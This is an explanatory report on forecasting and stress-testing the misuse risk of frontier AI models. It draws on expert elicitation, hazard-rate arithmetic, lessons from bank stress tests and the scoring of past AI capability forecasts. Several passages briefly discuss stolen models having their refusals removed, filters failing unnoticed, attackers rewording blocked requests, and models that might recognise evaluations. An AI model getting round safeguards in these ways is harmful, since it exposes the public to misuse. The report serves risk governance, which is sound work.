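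Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They argue that publishing the figures lets experts see precisely which number they disagree about, which is impossible with a rating such as "low". That is a good argument for developers to publish their inputs as well as their results.

### Where the numbers come from

No data directly link a benchmark score to the number of attacks, so the key inputs come from structured expert elicitation, a formal procedure for getting probabilities from specialists and combining them. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each input and each level of AI capability, every expert gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They first did this alone, then discussed their reasons in an online workshop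 and gave a second set of estimates. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events in many fields, facilitated the workshop.

The ransomware scenario alone required about 50 estimates from each expert. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Some gave narrow ranges even when their best guess was far from everyone else's. One expert, apparently overlooking the baseline, estimated that an input would be a third of its value without AI. Another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

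The nine experts covered only this scenario because the procedure takes so long. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk estimated by the human experts could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimate.

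The finding about seven scenarios out of nine therefore rests mostly on simulated experts. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI seemed to reduce expected harm. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the high values that raise an average. The narrower ranges come from the method, so the apparent reductions are weak evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful.

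The basic objection to elicitation is that nobody can check the experts' estimates. Murray and colleagues accept that the estimates are subjective but point out that nuclear safety also relies on expert judgement. They add that researchers can't run direct experiments on models that don't exist yet and can't realistically recruit state hackers to attack defence companies. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking individual links instead, for example by running a trial in which novices attempt one step with and without AI, then comparing the results with the experts' estimates. They also warn of circularity when language models estimate the risks of language models, especially if future models can recognise what the estimates are for.

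### Disasters that haven't happened

A pathway model can cover only the attacks that someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to think of more. One team writes detailed stories of possible AI disasters. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, estimate how often each disaster might happen and how much it would cost. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process repeats.

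The idea has a precedent in US terrorism insurance. In 2024 a federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The programme specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues want AI risk analysts to do exercises like this routinely.

To combine frequency and severity, they start from a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process:

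*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*<sub>*N*(*t*)</sub>

The total loss *X*(*t*) is the sum of the losses *Z* from each of the *N*(*t*) events up to time *t*. In the simplest version, events happen independently at a constant average rate, and the expected total loss is that rate times *t* times the average loss per event.

Carpenter and colleagues concede that their process can't rule out that the worst disaster is one nobody has imagined. But they argue that each round identifies some events that nobody had imagined before, so the estimates should be better than ones based only on past events. They also expect the process to reduce excessive fears, because a disaster that sounds likely in outline may look implausible once someone has to describe every step.

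The Atlanta exercise supports only half of the proposal, however. Insurers were asked how much they would lose if the bomb went off, but not how likely that was. Underwriters may be good at pricing damage to buildings and businesses in an imaginary attack, but that doesn't show they can estimate how often an unprecedented attack will happen. A projection over six or twelve months depends heavily on that frequency.

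### From a yearly rate to a chance of harm

A constant rate doesn't suit a developer whose models are becoming more dangerous. The hazard rate, written λ(*t*), is the expected number of harmful events per year at a given moment, and it can change during the period. If events happen independently, the chance of at least one within a period *T* is

P(at least one event) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ λ(*t*) d*t*)

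The integral adds up the hazard rate over the period to give the expected number of events. The exponential turns that number into the chance of no events, and subtracting that chance from 1 gives the chance of one or more.

The invented developer expects to cross its 64-hour tier at month 8. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.02 a year before then (one event every 50 years) and 0.20 a year afterwards (one every five years).

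| Reporting horizon | Expected number of events | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 0.02 × 6/12 = 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 12 months | 0.02 × 8/12 + 0.20 × 4/12 = 0.08 | 7.7% |

The six-month report leaves out most of the year's risk, because seven-eighths of the expected events fall in the second half. Doubling the six-month figure gives a risk of 2% for the year, about a quarter of the correct value.

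Both rates are invented, and real ones would be the least certain input in the calculation. The 12-month risk would be 3.0% if the rate after the crossing were 0.05 instead of 0.20, and 24% if it were 0.80. A fourfold error in either direction is plausible, because human and simulated experts can differ more than tenfold on a familiar crime like ransomware. Rates for catastrophes are even harder to estimate because, as Jackson and colleagues note, the events that would show whether a model is accurate haven't happened.

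The formula also leaves out the size of the loss. If each event cost $2 billion on average, the expected loss over 12 months would be 0.08 × $2 billion, or $160 million. But the most likely outcome is no loss, and a single event would typically cost far more than $160 million. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. A developer can calculate this by counting only events above that size in the hazard rate.

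### How much risk per year is acceptable?

A figure of 7.7% becomes useful for decisions once the developer has said how much risk it will accept. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls this a risk tolerance and recommends that developers express it as probability times severity per unit of time. Some companies have published numbers that cover only part of this. For example, xAI defines catastrophic misuse as an event that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, but that definition sets only a severity, without a probability or a period.

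Severity is often hard to put into numbers, but Campos and colleagues argue that a developer can describe the harm in words and still give a probability. Their example is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set such limits, as aviation regulators do. Until then, they want companies to publish their own, since a company that decides which safeguards are good enough has already accepted some level of risk without stating it.

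The developer then turns the tolerance into two measurable quantities. A key risk indicator, such as a score on a hacking test, is a proxy for the danger. A key control indicator, such as the share of attacks that the safeguards stop, is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards. A risk model gives the minimum safeguard strength needed for a given tolerance and level of danger.

Suppose the invented developer limits the chance of any harmful event to 10% a year. A constant hazard rate of −ln(0.9), or about 0.105 a year, would just reach that limit. After the crossing the rate is 0.20, so new safeguards would have to prevent about 47% of harmful events. If a later model raised the rate to 0.40, they would have to prevent 74%. Counting blocked requests wouldn't measure the share of harmful events prevented, since attackers can reword requests that are blocked.

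The developer's risk for the coming 12 months is 7.7%, which is within the limit, but its risk for the 12 months after the crossing is 18%. Campos and colleagues want risk to stay acceptable at all times, so the developer should compare the limit with the hazard rate at each moment, not only with the total for the reporting year. On that reading, it needs the stronger safeguards by month 8. If these take ten months to build and the developer starts today, Campos and colleagues would have it pause development until the safeguards are ready.

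## How can a risk projection be tested under adverse scenarios?

A developer can test a risk projection by replacing its baseline assumptions with worse ones and calculating the risk again. In a hypothetical example, a developer's six-month risk rises from 1.0% to 4.9% when progress speeds up and safeguards weaken. US regulators have tested large banks this way since 2009. The steps are easy enough to copy, but it is hard to model the losses a scenario would cause. Bank regulators have had decades of data for their models and have still sometimes been badly wrong.

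### How the Federal Reserve tests a bank

In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a paper for Microsoft's research on AI testing, Judge describes how banks are tested under adverse scenarios. The regulator usually writes one or more scenarios, the bank supplies the data, and the regulator's own model calculates how the bank would fare. Banks also run tests with their own models, and these tests help supervisors assess how well each bank manages risk.

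A scenario is a set of economic figures that change over time. This year the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, applied a two-year scenario to 32 banks. In it, unemployment rises by almost 5.5 percentage points to a peak of 10%, house prices fall by about 30%, and commercial property prices fall by 39%. Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden market shock, and some must assume a default by the firm with which they have the most at stake. The Fed says its scenarios are not forecasts, so the results are projections in the sense used here.

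The model then estimates each bank's losses, income and capital. Capital is the shareholders' money in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. In June, the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that the 32 banks would lose more than $708 billion on loans, including about $200 billion on credit cards. Their combined capital ratio would fall by only 1.6 percentage points, and every bank would stay above its minimum.

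Normally the projected fall in a bank's capital ratio determines how much extra capital it must hold. A bank whose ratio would fall by four percentage points needs a buffer of roughly four points above the minimum, and no bank's buffer can be smaller than 2.5 points. A weak result can also lead to closer supervision, according to the American Action Forum's *The Evolution of Bank Stress Testing and the Significance of Opening Scenarios*. Banks that have too little capital usually rebuild it by paying less to shareholders, as Judge explains. This year's results did not change the buffers, because the Fed has frozen them until 2027 while it takes public comments on its models.

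*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed adopted new stress test rules on 30 September by six votes to one. The Fed will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's last two results, so a bank with projected falls of three and then five points will need a buffer of four. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste* reports that the Fed expects the changes to cut yearly swings in the requirements by about half. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the rules, argued that they would significantly weaken the test and leave it without credibility. Banks seem to prefer the new rules, as their trade groups dropped a lawsuit against the testing regime on 3 December, according to *Bank Groups Drop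 Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* (Hill, 2026).

### Why several scenarios, and why three years

Feldberg (2024), who worked on the 2009 test as a Fed analyst, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that stress tests should use multiple scenarios. For example, the scenario in the Fed's 2023 test was a standard recession in which interest rates fall, while central banks were raising rates steeply to fight inflation. A bank can be safe when rates fall but in trouble when they rise, and a single scenario can't include both. With three to five scenarios, a regulator could base each bank's buffer on the average of its two worst results, so that one odd scenario would not decide it.

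The length of the projection in a bank stress test is a compromise. Loans go bad slowly, so a short test misses some of the losses, but models get less reliable the further ahead they project. The Fed projects nine quarters, the European Central Bank three years and the Bank of England five. Three years is a reasonable middle because it is long enough to cover a slow recession and short enough that the bank's managers can still act on the result. Quarterly steps are better than yearly ones because a bank can run out of capital partway through a year even if its income for the whole year would have covered the losses.

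The three-year horizon suits loans, but a developer shouldn't copy it. If task length doubles every four months, it doubles nine times in three years, which would take the hypothetical developer's figure from 16 hours to about 8,200 hours. No one has data on models like that. The argument for short time steps still applies, because an annual average can hide a jump in risk in month 5.

### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing

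Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, companies set up by the US government, buy and guarantee home loans. From 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, required them to hold enough capital to survive ten years of bad conditions in housing and interest rates. Prominent economists concluded that a company meeting this standard had practically no risk of insolvency. Both companies met the standard in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force. In September 2008 the government took them over, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the US Treasury.

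In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the part of OFHEO's model that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's business. OFHEO had estimated the model on loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, although lending practices changed a lot. During the crisis, borrowers defaulted four to five times as often as the model predicted. When Frame and colleagues re-estimated it every quarter and added variables such as credit scores, it showed a capital shortage about a year before the government took over the two companies.

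OFHEO's scenario was also too mild. It assumed that house prices would fall by 11% from peak to trough, but they actually fell by 18%. Frame and colleagues don't think this alone makes it a bad test, because the drawbacks of a scenario harsh enough to rule out any failure might outweigh its benefits. They do criticise OFHEO for letting prices rise over the first ten quarters, when new loans are most likely to default. With the actual path of prices and the improved model, the test would have shown the shortage at the end of 2006.

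A third problem was that the test assumed "no new business", so it covered only loans already on the books. More than half of the companies' loans that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007. Even under the improved test, the companies would have needed no capital to survive the same crash two years earlier, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. Congress's auditors had advised against including future loans because any assumption about them would be speculative.

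A risk report limited to current models, like Anthropic's in February, makes the same assumption. The auditors' objection also applies to covering the next model, since the developer has to guess what it will be like. But leaving that model out is also a guess, and almost certainly a bad one for a company that releases several models a year.

OFHEO had reasons for not updating its model. The law required it to describe the test in enough detail for anyone to reproduce it, and OFHEO published every equation, which made each change slow. It also depended on Congress for its annual budget, while the two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. Full disclosure let the companies take risks that the model measured poorly. This somewhat supports Barr's worry about the new Fed rules, although the Fed plans to revise its models regularly. Freezing the model was probably a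 worse mistake than publishing it. An AI regulator could publish its scenarios and methods as long as it changed them every round.

### Dexia and the scenario nobody wrote

In October 2011 the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia came close to collapse, less than 12 weeks after passing a stress test by the European Banking Authority (EBA). The EBA had not used a scenario in which governments defaulted on their debt, according to City AM's *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt*. The EBA's chairman, Andrea Enria, admitted that it had failed to reassure markets, especially because of how it treated government debt.

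The European Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) describes an adverse scenario in which output was four percentage points below the baseline and banks took losses on government bonds they held for trading. Banks also had to set aside more money for the rest of the government debt they held. The EBA had therefore identified the risk from government debt, but the shock it chose was too small.

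Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011) reports that the European Commission defended the test by saying that debt markets had deteriorated since July. They had, but a stress test is supposed to cover worsening conditions. Trouble with government debt was also not hard to imagine in July 2011, since Greece had needed an international rescue the year before.

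A developer that writes its own scenarios will find it awkward to publish one in which its model is stolen or a filter has been off for months without anyone noticing, just as a public body finds it awkward to publish one in which governments default. This is a good reason to have someone else write at least one of the scenarios.

Regulators are also more willing to run a harsh test if they can deal with a bad result. By early 2009 Congress had given the US Treasury $700 billion, which the Treasury could use to rescue banks that failed the test and couldn't raise money elsewhere. Judge considers this backstop critical to the test's rigour and credibility, and InsuranceNewsNet's *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), a reposted speech, also gives it much of the credit. An AI regulator would need some equivalent, such as the power to delay a release or restrict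 access. Neither power helps once people have downloaded a model and can run it themselves.

### Estimating losses from an attack that has never happened

Pantos's *Feeling Stressed?* reviews the stress tests that UK regulators prescribe for banks and insurers. The Atlanta car-bomb exercise described earlier is the more useful precedent for AI because it involves a kind of attack that has never happened.

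An insurer can estimate its losses from a hypothetical bombing by counting the buildings it covers nearby and estimating the damage to each. If it covers 40 buildings worth $50 million each and expects to pay 30% of their value, it would lose $600 million. It can compare that loss with its capital without knowing how likely the attack is.

A developer could test its projection by assuming that a criminal group obtains a working copy of its model at the start of month 3. It would then estimate how soon the group could remove the model's refusals, which attacks the group could attempt, and what the developer could still do. The result is an estimate of the risk if the model is stolen. The chance of theft needs a separate forecast, but the developer can learn whether its plans would work even if it has no good basis for that forecast.

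### What to change in an AI projection

At least five things could go wrong within a reporting horizon. The public evidence for them is uneven.

| What goes wrong | Effect on the calculation | Evidence on its size | Evidence on how often it happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress speeds up | Model passes the tier earlier | Good | Some |
| Better elicitation | Task length jumps at once | Good for some techniques | Little |
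| A safeguard fails | Hazard rate rises | Some | Little |
| Someone steals the model | Hazard rate rises and the developer can't bring it back down | Very little | Very little |
| A rival releases a similar model | Attackers have another option, and the developer may relax its safeguards | Little | Good, since release dates are public |

The speed of progress has the most data, including AISI's doubling times and Anthropic's capability index. Both show that the normal pace has changed within months, so an adverse scenario should define speed as a multiple of the latest baseline, such as 1.6 times as fast, rather than as a fixed doubling time. OFHEO's experience shows how a regulator can go wrong by leaving its numbers unchanged for years.

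AISI's experiment with larger token budgets is evidence that elicitation can produce a sevenfold jump on cyber tasks, but it doesn't show how likely such a jump is in the next six months. Similarly, the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters shows that a safeguard failure can last longer than the six months a report covers, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often such failures happen. Red-teaming can show how quickly testers get past a filter, but it won't reveal that the filter is missing from part of the company's traffic.

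A developer can't undo the theft of a model. It can repair a filter or withdraw a model from its website, but it can't monitor or switch off a copy on someone else's computers. The extra risk would continue through every later reporting period until the stolen model became obsolete or defences improved.

A rival's release is the easiest of the five scenarios to misread, because attackers may switch to the rival's model and lower the developer's own hazard rate even though the public is in more danger. The developer should report that fall separately and not present it as an improvement in safety. The developer may also relax its own rules in response to the release. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that Anthropic has allowed for lower safeguards if another company passes a capability threshold without them.

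### The invented developer under stress

In the baseline, the length of tasks the hypothetical developer's model can complete doubles every 4 months and passes the 64-hour tier at month 8. The hazard rate is 0.02 harmful events a year before month 8 and 0.20 afterwards.

Now suppose that the task length doubles every 2.5 months, which is 1.6 times as fast. Two doublings take 5 months, so the model spends the last month of the six-month period above the tier:

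Expected events = 0.02 × 5/12 + 0.20 × 1/12 = 0.025

Chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−0.025) = 2.5%

If safeguards also fail in a way that doubles both hazard rates, the expected number of events doubles to 0.05 and the chance of at least one event rises to 4.9%. The table also includes a safeguard failure on its own and an elicitation jump that doubles the task length on the first day.

| Scenario | Tier passed | 6-month risk | 12-month risk |
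| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Month 8 | 1.0% | 7.7% |
| Faster progress | Month 5 | 2.5% | 11.8% |
| Safeguard failure | Month 8 | 2.0% | 14.8% |
| Faster progress and safeguard failure | Month 5 | 4.9% | 22.1% |
| Elicitation jump | Month 4 | 3.9% | 13.1% |

A developer that tests one shock at a time will miss the extra risk that arises when the two shocks occur together. Over six months, faster progress alone adds 1.5 percentage points to the projected risk and the safeguard failure alone adds 1.0, but together they add 3.9, because the failure doubles a hazard rate that faster progress has already raised.

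The developer's 12-month risk is within the limit of 10% a year that it set itself only in the baseline. If its stronger safeguards take ten months to build and it starts today, it would have to keep its models below the tier for two months in the baseline and for five months under faster progress. These delays are more useful to know than the percentages because managers can decide now whether they could accept a five-month delay or should spend more to finish the safeguards sooner.

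The stress test also makes the six-month result depend on the weakest number in the calculation, the hazard rate above the tier. In the baseline, that rate has no effect on the result because the model doesn't reach the tier in time. Under faster progress, the six-month risk would be 1.2% if the rate were 0.05 instead of 0.20, and 7.2% if it were 0.80. The 2.5% figure is therefore rough, but the change in the crossing date doesn't depend on the hazard rates.

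The developer should also say how likely the scenario is. The distribution used for its forecast gives a 9% chance that the doubling time is 2.5 months or less. At that probability, the scenario is severe but plausible, so a cautious developer would also want to test a harsher one.

### Working back from an unacceptable result

In a reverse stress test on geopolitical risk, the European Central Bank asked banks to find plausible events that would cost them three percentage points of capital. This method can reveal dangers that the standard scenarios leave out, but it is less useful for deciding how much capital a bank needs.

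Suppose the invented developer's board wants to know what could push the six-month risk above 2%, double the baseline. That requires about 0.0202 expected events. If the model passes the tier at month *c*, then

0.02 × *c*/12 + 0.20 × (6 − *c*)/12 = 0.0202

which gives *c* = 5.3 months. Passing the tier takes two doublings, so the risk exceeds 2% once the doubling time falls below about 2.7 months. The developer's own distribution gives this a chance of about 12%.

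This can happen without faster progress. With the doubling time still at 4 months, the model also passes the tier at month 5.3 if its task length today is about 25 hours instead of 16. Better elicitation could raise it that much, or a model measured at 16 hours could easily be at 25 already, because METR's intervals are so wide at this length. Slightly more than doubling both hazard rates would also be enough. Of these three routes, the developer can do most about the measurement error before its next report.

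The 12-month risk is even closer to its limit, passing 10% if the doubling time falls below about 3.2 months. A developer that published only its baseline of 7.7% would appear comfortably within the limit, even though the same distribution implies a 25% chance, by the developer's own estimate, that faster progress alone would push the risk over it.

A company that has signed the EU code could start from the conditions the code already requires it to list, and calculate how much each would have to change to break its limit.

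### What does not carry over from banking

A bank test ends by comparing losses with capital, both in dollars. AI developers have no comparable reserve against the harm they might cause. Money can compensate some victims of a cyberattack, but it can't make up for deaths, and most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. The closest equivalent to capital is a limit on risk, such as the hypothetical developer's 10% a year. Without a limit, the developer can calculate that its risk rises to 11.8% but can't tell whether it passed.

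The second gap is the limited loss history. OFHEO had 18 years of mortgage data and still underestimated defaults by a factor of four or five. The American Action Forum notes that bank stress tests generally struggle with dangers that have little precedent, such as cyber events and new financial products. Nearly all serious AI risks have little precedent, so the method is weakest for the risks AI developers most need to test.

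There is also no agreed loss model for AI. The Fed can put 32 banks through the same scenario and the same model, so differences in the results come mainly from the banks. If two AI developers used the same scenario but their own risk models, one might report a 2% risk and the other 20% for equally dangerous products. Until someone builds a common model, a regulator could give every developer the same hazard rates. The rates would be inaccurate, but because every developer would use the same ones, the results would still show which developer is closest to a tier and which has the slowest safeguards.

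A regulator's main advantage is that it can compare companies, while each company knows more about itself than the regulator does but little about its competitors. Under the current AI rules, the regulator gives up most of that advantage by letting each company choose its own scenarios. If the regulator sets a standard scenario instead, companies may prepare for it and neglect other dangers. The regulator can limit this by changing the scenario every year and counting only the models and safeguards a company had on a set date before the scenario's release.

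### Proposals and exercises so far

Very few proposals for AI resemble a bank stress test, and there appears to be no published case of a regulator giving several frontier developers the same adverse scenario and comparing the projected risks.

The most detailed recent proposal is Mengesha's Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for every relevant scenario, stating the threshold at which they would act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies could also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their threshold was met.

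For a stolen-model scenario, the registry might show that a developer expects cloud providers to block anyone running the model, while the providers have no way to recognise it. The developer's own risk calculation would not reveal that problem. However, the registry tests responses rather than the size of the risk, so well-matched plans could still leave the chance of harm far too high. Mengesha acknowledges that companies have reasons to resist, since they would bear the costs of preparing while everyone benefited.

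In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee urged regulators to start stress-testing the financial system against AI-driven market shocks, according to Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026). Over three-quarters of UK financial firms use AI, and many could react to a crisis in the same way if they rely on similar models. QA Financial's *Standard Chartered legal head flags urgent push for AI stress testing* reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told the committee's inquiry that such tests could be "extremely valuable". The tests would show whether banks can withstand an AI failure, but would not measure how likely a developer's model is to cause one.

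Microsoft drew on eight fields for its work on AI testing, including aviation, medicines and banking. Its *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* cites bank stress testing as an example of an adaptive approach, in which regulators may use tests more to learn about risks than to trigger enforcement. That description fits exploratory scenarios better than the Fed's main test, whose results normally set each bank's capital requirement. The Bank of England introduced exploratory scenarios in 2015 to study unfamiliar risks without changing any bank's requirements, and it publishes only combined results.

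An exploratory exercise is probably the right way to start with AI. The EU's AI Office could ask each signatory of its code to recalculate one cyber risk over six months, assuming progress 1.6 times as fast and one named safeguard switched off. Companies would submit their inputs, the date they would pass the next tier and the date the matching safeguard would be ready. Even if the resulting probabilities were unreliable, the AI Office would learn which companies expect to reach the tier before their safeguards are finished.

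## How accurate have forecasts of AI capabilities been?

To run a stress test, a developer has to forecast both a baseline and how likely the adverse scenario is. Forecasters have usually underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks, though over a single year the median forecast of a large group has sometimes been almost exactly right. The largest errors were in mathematics, where AI did within about a year what most experts had expected to take several. Fewer forecasts of AI's effects on the world have been scored, and those have erred in both directions.

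### How to score a forecast

The Brier score measures the error of a probability forecast. Take the forecast probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. For a forecast of 80%:

Event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

Event doesn't happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) gives averages of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI on one set of questions. Scores can be compared only when they come from the same questions, because easier questions produce lower scores.

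Calibration, or how well a forecaster's percentages match how often things happen, is a separate test that requires many outcomes. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms, which found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, with systematic bias in some important areas. Most sets of AI forecasts have fewer than a dozen outcomes, and some larger sets have no probabilities. The State of AI Report (2026), for example, has graded 69 of its own yearly predictions and counts 33 as hits, but without probabilities nobody can tell whether the predictions were overconfident.

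Forecasters can also be consistently wrong in one direction. Suppose two developers each forecast four test scores and miss every one by 10 points. One is too high twice and too low twice, while the other is too low every time. Their errors are the same size, but a regulator can correct for the second developer's bias by adding 10 points to its next forecast. In a risk report, forecasts that are too low are also more dangerous, because they lead the developer to start building safeguards too late.

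### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions had known answers. The table gives the probability each group assigned to four results that AI later achieved.

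| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters averaged 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. If these are the chances they gave of AI doing at least as well as it did, unbiased forecasters would have averaged about 50%.

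The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. So these forecasters didn't underestimate technology in general. But they made their AI forecasts before ChatGPT came out, and later forecasters had much more evidence.

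### Two sets of forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends to the public, surveyed 421 people about what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). Most respondents had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they expected faster progress than most experts did.

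In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for January 2026 based only on trend lines. They made these with a two-step method that used users' ratings of chatbots as the general measure of ability. The table compares both sets of forecasts with the outcomes in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Outcome |
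| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | No forecast | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | No forecast | 40.7% |

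The survey's median forecast was almost exactly right on two tests and 20 points too low on Cybench. Epoch AI suggests that the Cybench forecast was too low because some respondents didn't extend the existing trend and many thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores on a hacking test.

The near-perfect median forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. A company's forecast could likewise be quite different if it were written a few weeks before such a release rather than after it.

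Pimpale and colleagues' percentages in the table assume strong elicitation. They also forecast that models with a simple set of tools would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench, both about 27 points below the outcomes. For SWE-bench Verified, the choice of elicitation changed the forecast by 33 points, several times the error of the strong-elicitation forecast. For RE-Bench, they had results only from weakly elicited models, which probably explains part of the error in that forecast.

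The method's typical error in backtests was about 9.5 percentage points. Its real forecasts were 6 points too high and 16 points too low, which is somewhat worse overall. The researchers had warned that this might happen because some of the backtest periods were only two months long. They also expected AI to match human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. AI did so by the end of 2025, which was within the interval, but a range of almost eight years is little help to a company deciding what to build in the next six months.

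About a third of the survey's respondents also gave 80% intervals. For the five tests, the share of intervals that contained the outcome ranged from 70% to 87% and averaged 81%, close to the ideal of 80%. For the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the share was only 58%. The test results are encouraging, but everyone was forecasting the same five scores, so a single surprising model could have made most respondents look overconfident.

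The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. Of these forecasts, this one comes closest to predicting when a model will pass a risk tier. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, which gives a Brier score of 0.26. That is slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge the respondents' accuracy. Nobody could score a fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025. A company that redefines its tiers can make its forecasts impossible to check, so it should keep scoring old forecasts against the old definitions.

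### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent in 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a year of the scenario's progress takes about 18 months.

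The 65% figure depends on how the graders weighted the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the group averaged by category to keep those seven from dominating the result. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group reported the lowest of these figures, but a fair grader could have reported any of them.

The scenario's largest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where it predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was only 74.5%. Progress on task length was 104% as fast as in the group's model but 66% as fast as in its published graph, because the graph contained an error. Readers had seen the graph, so they had reason to think the forecast had failed. Developers can avoid this problem by publishing the numbers behind their charts.

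The group also marked itself down for overestimating how much AI was speeding up AI research, but that forecast is no longer obviously too high. The scenario had AI multiplying the pace of software research by 1.9 at the end of 2026. METR's recent assessment found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, though the two measures aren't the same. However, Naam found that OpenAI's internal task lengths grew much more slowly than in the scenario.

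Progress in 2026 has been faster than some careful forecasters expected. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in AI Digest's 2025 survey, made ten predictions in January 2026 and scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. By mid-August AI had done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably done a third. It had also arguably done one of the harder ones, producing mathematics good enough for a top journal. Her probabilities implied that AI would do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December, so she may turn out to be well calibrated, but she estimates that milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster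 than she predicted.

The AI 2027 group's predictions were therefore too fast by a factor of about 1.5, and Cotra's were too slow by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. Errors of that size are ordinary under the invented developer's distribution for its doubling time, in which one standard deviation is a factor of about 1.4. Two self-graded sets of predictions aren't enough to confirm that width, but they make a much narrower distribution hard to defend.

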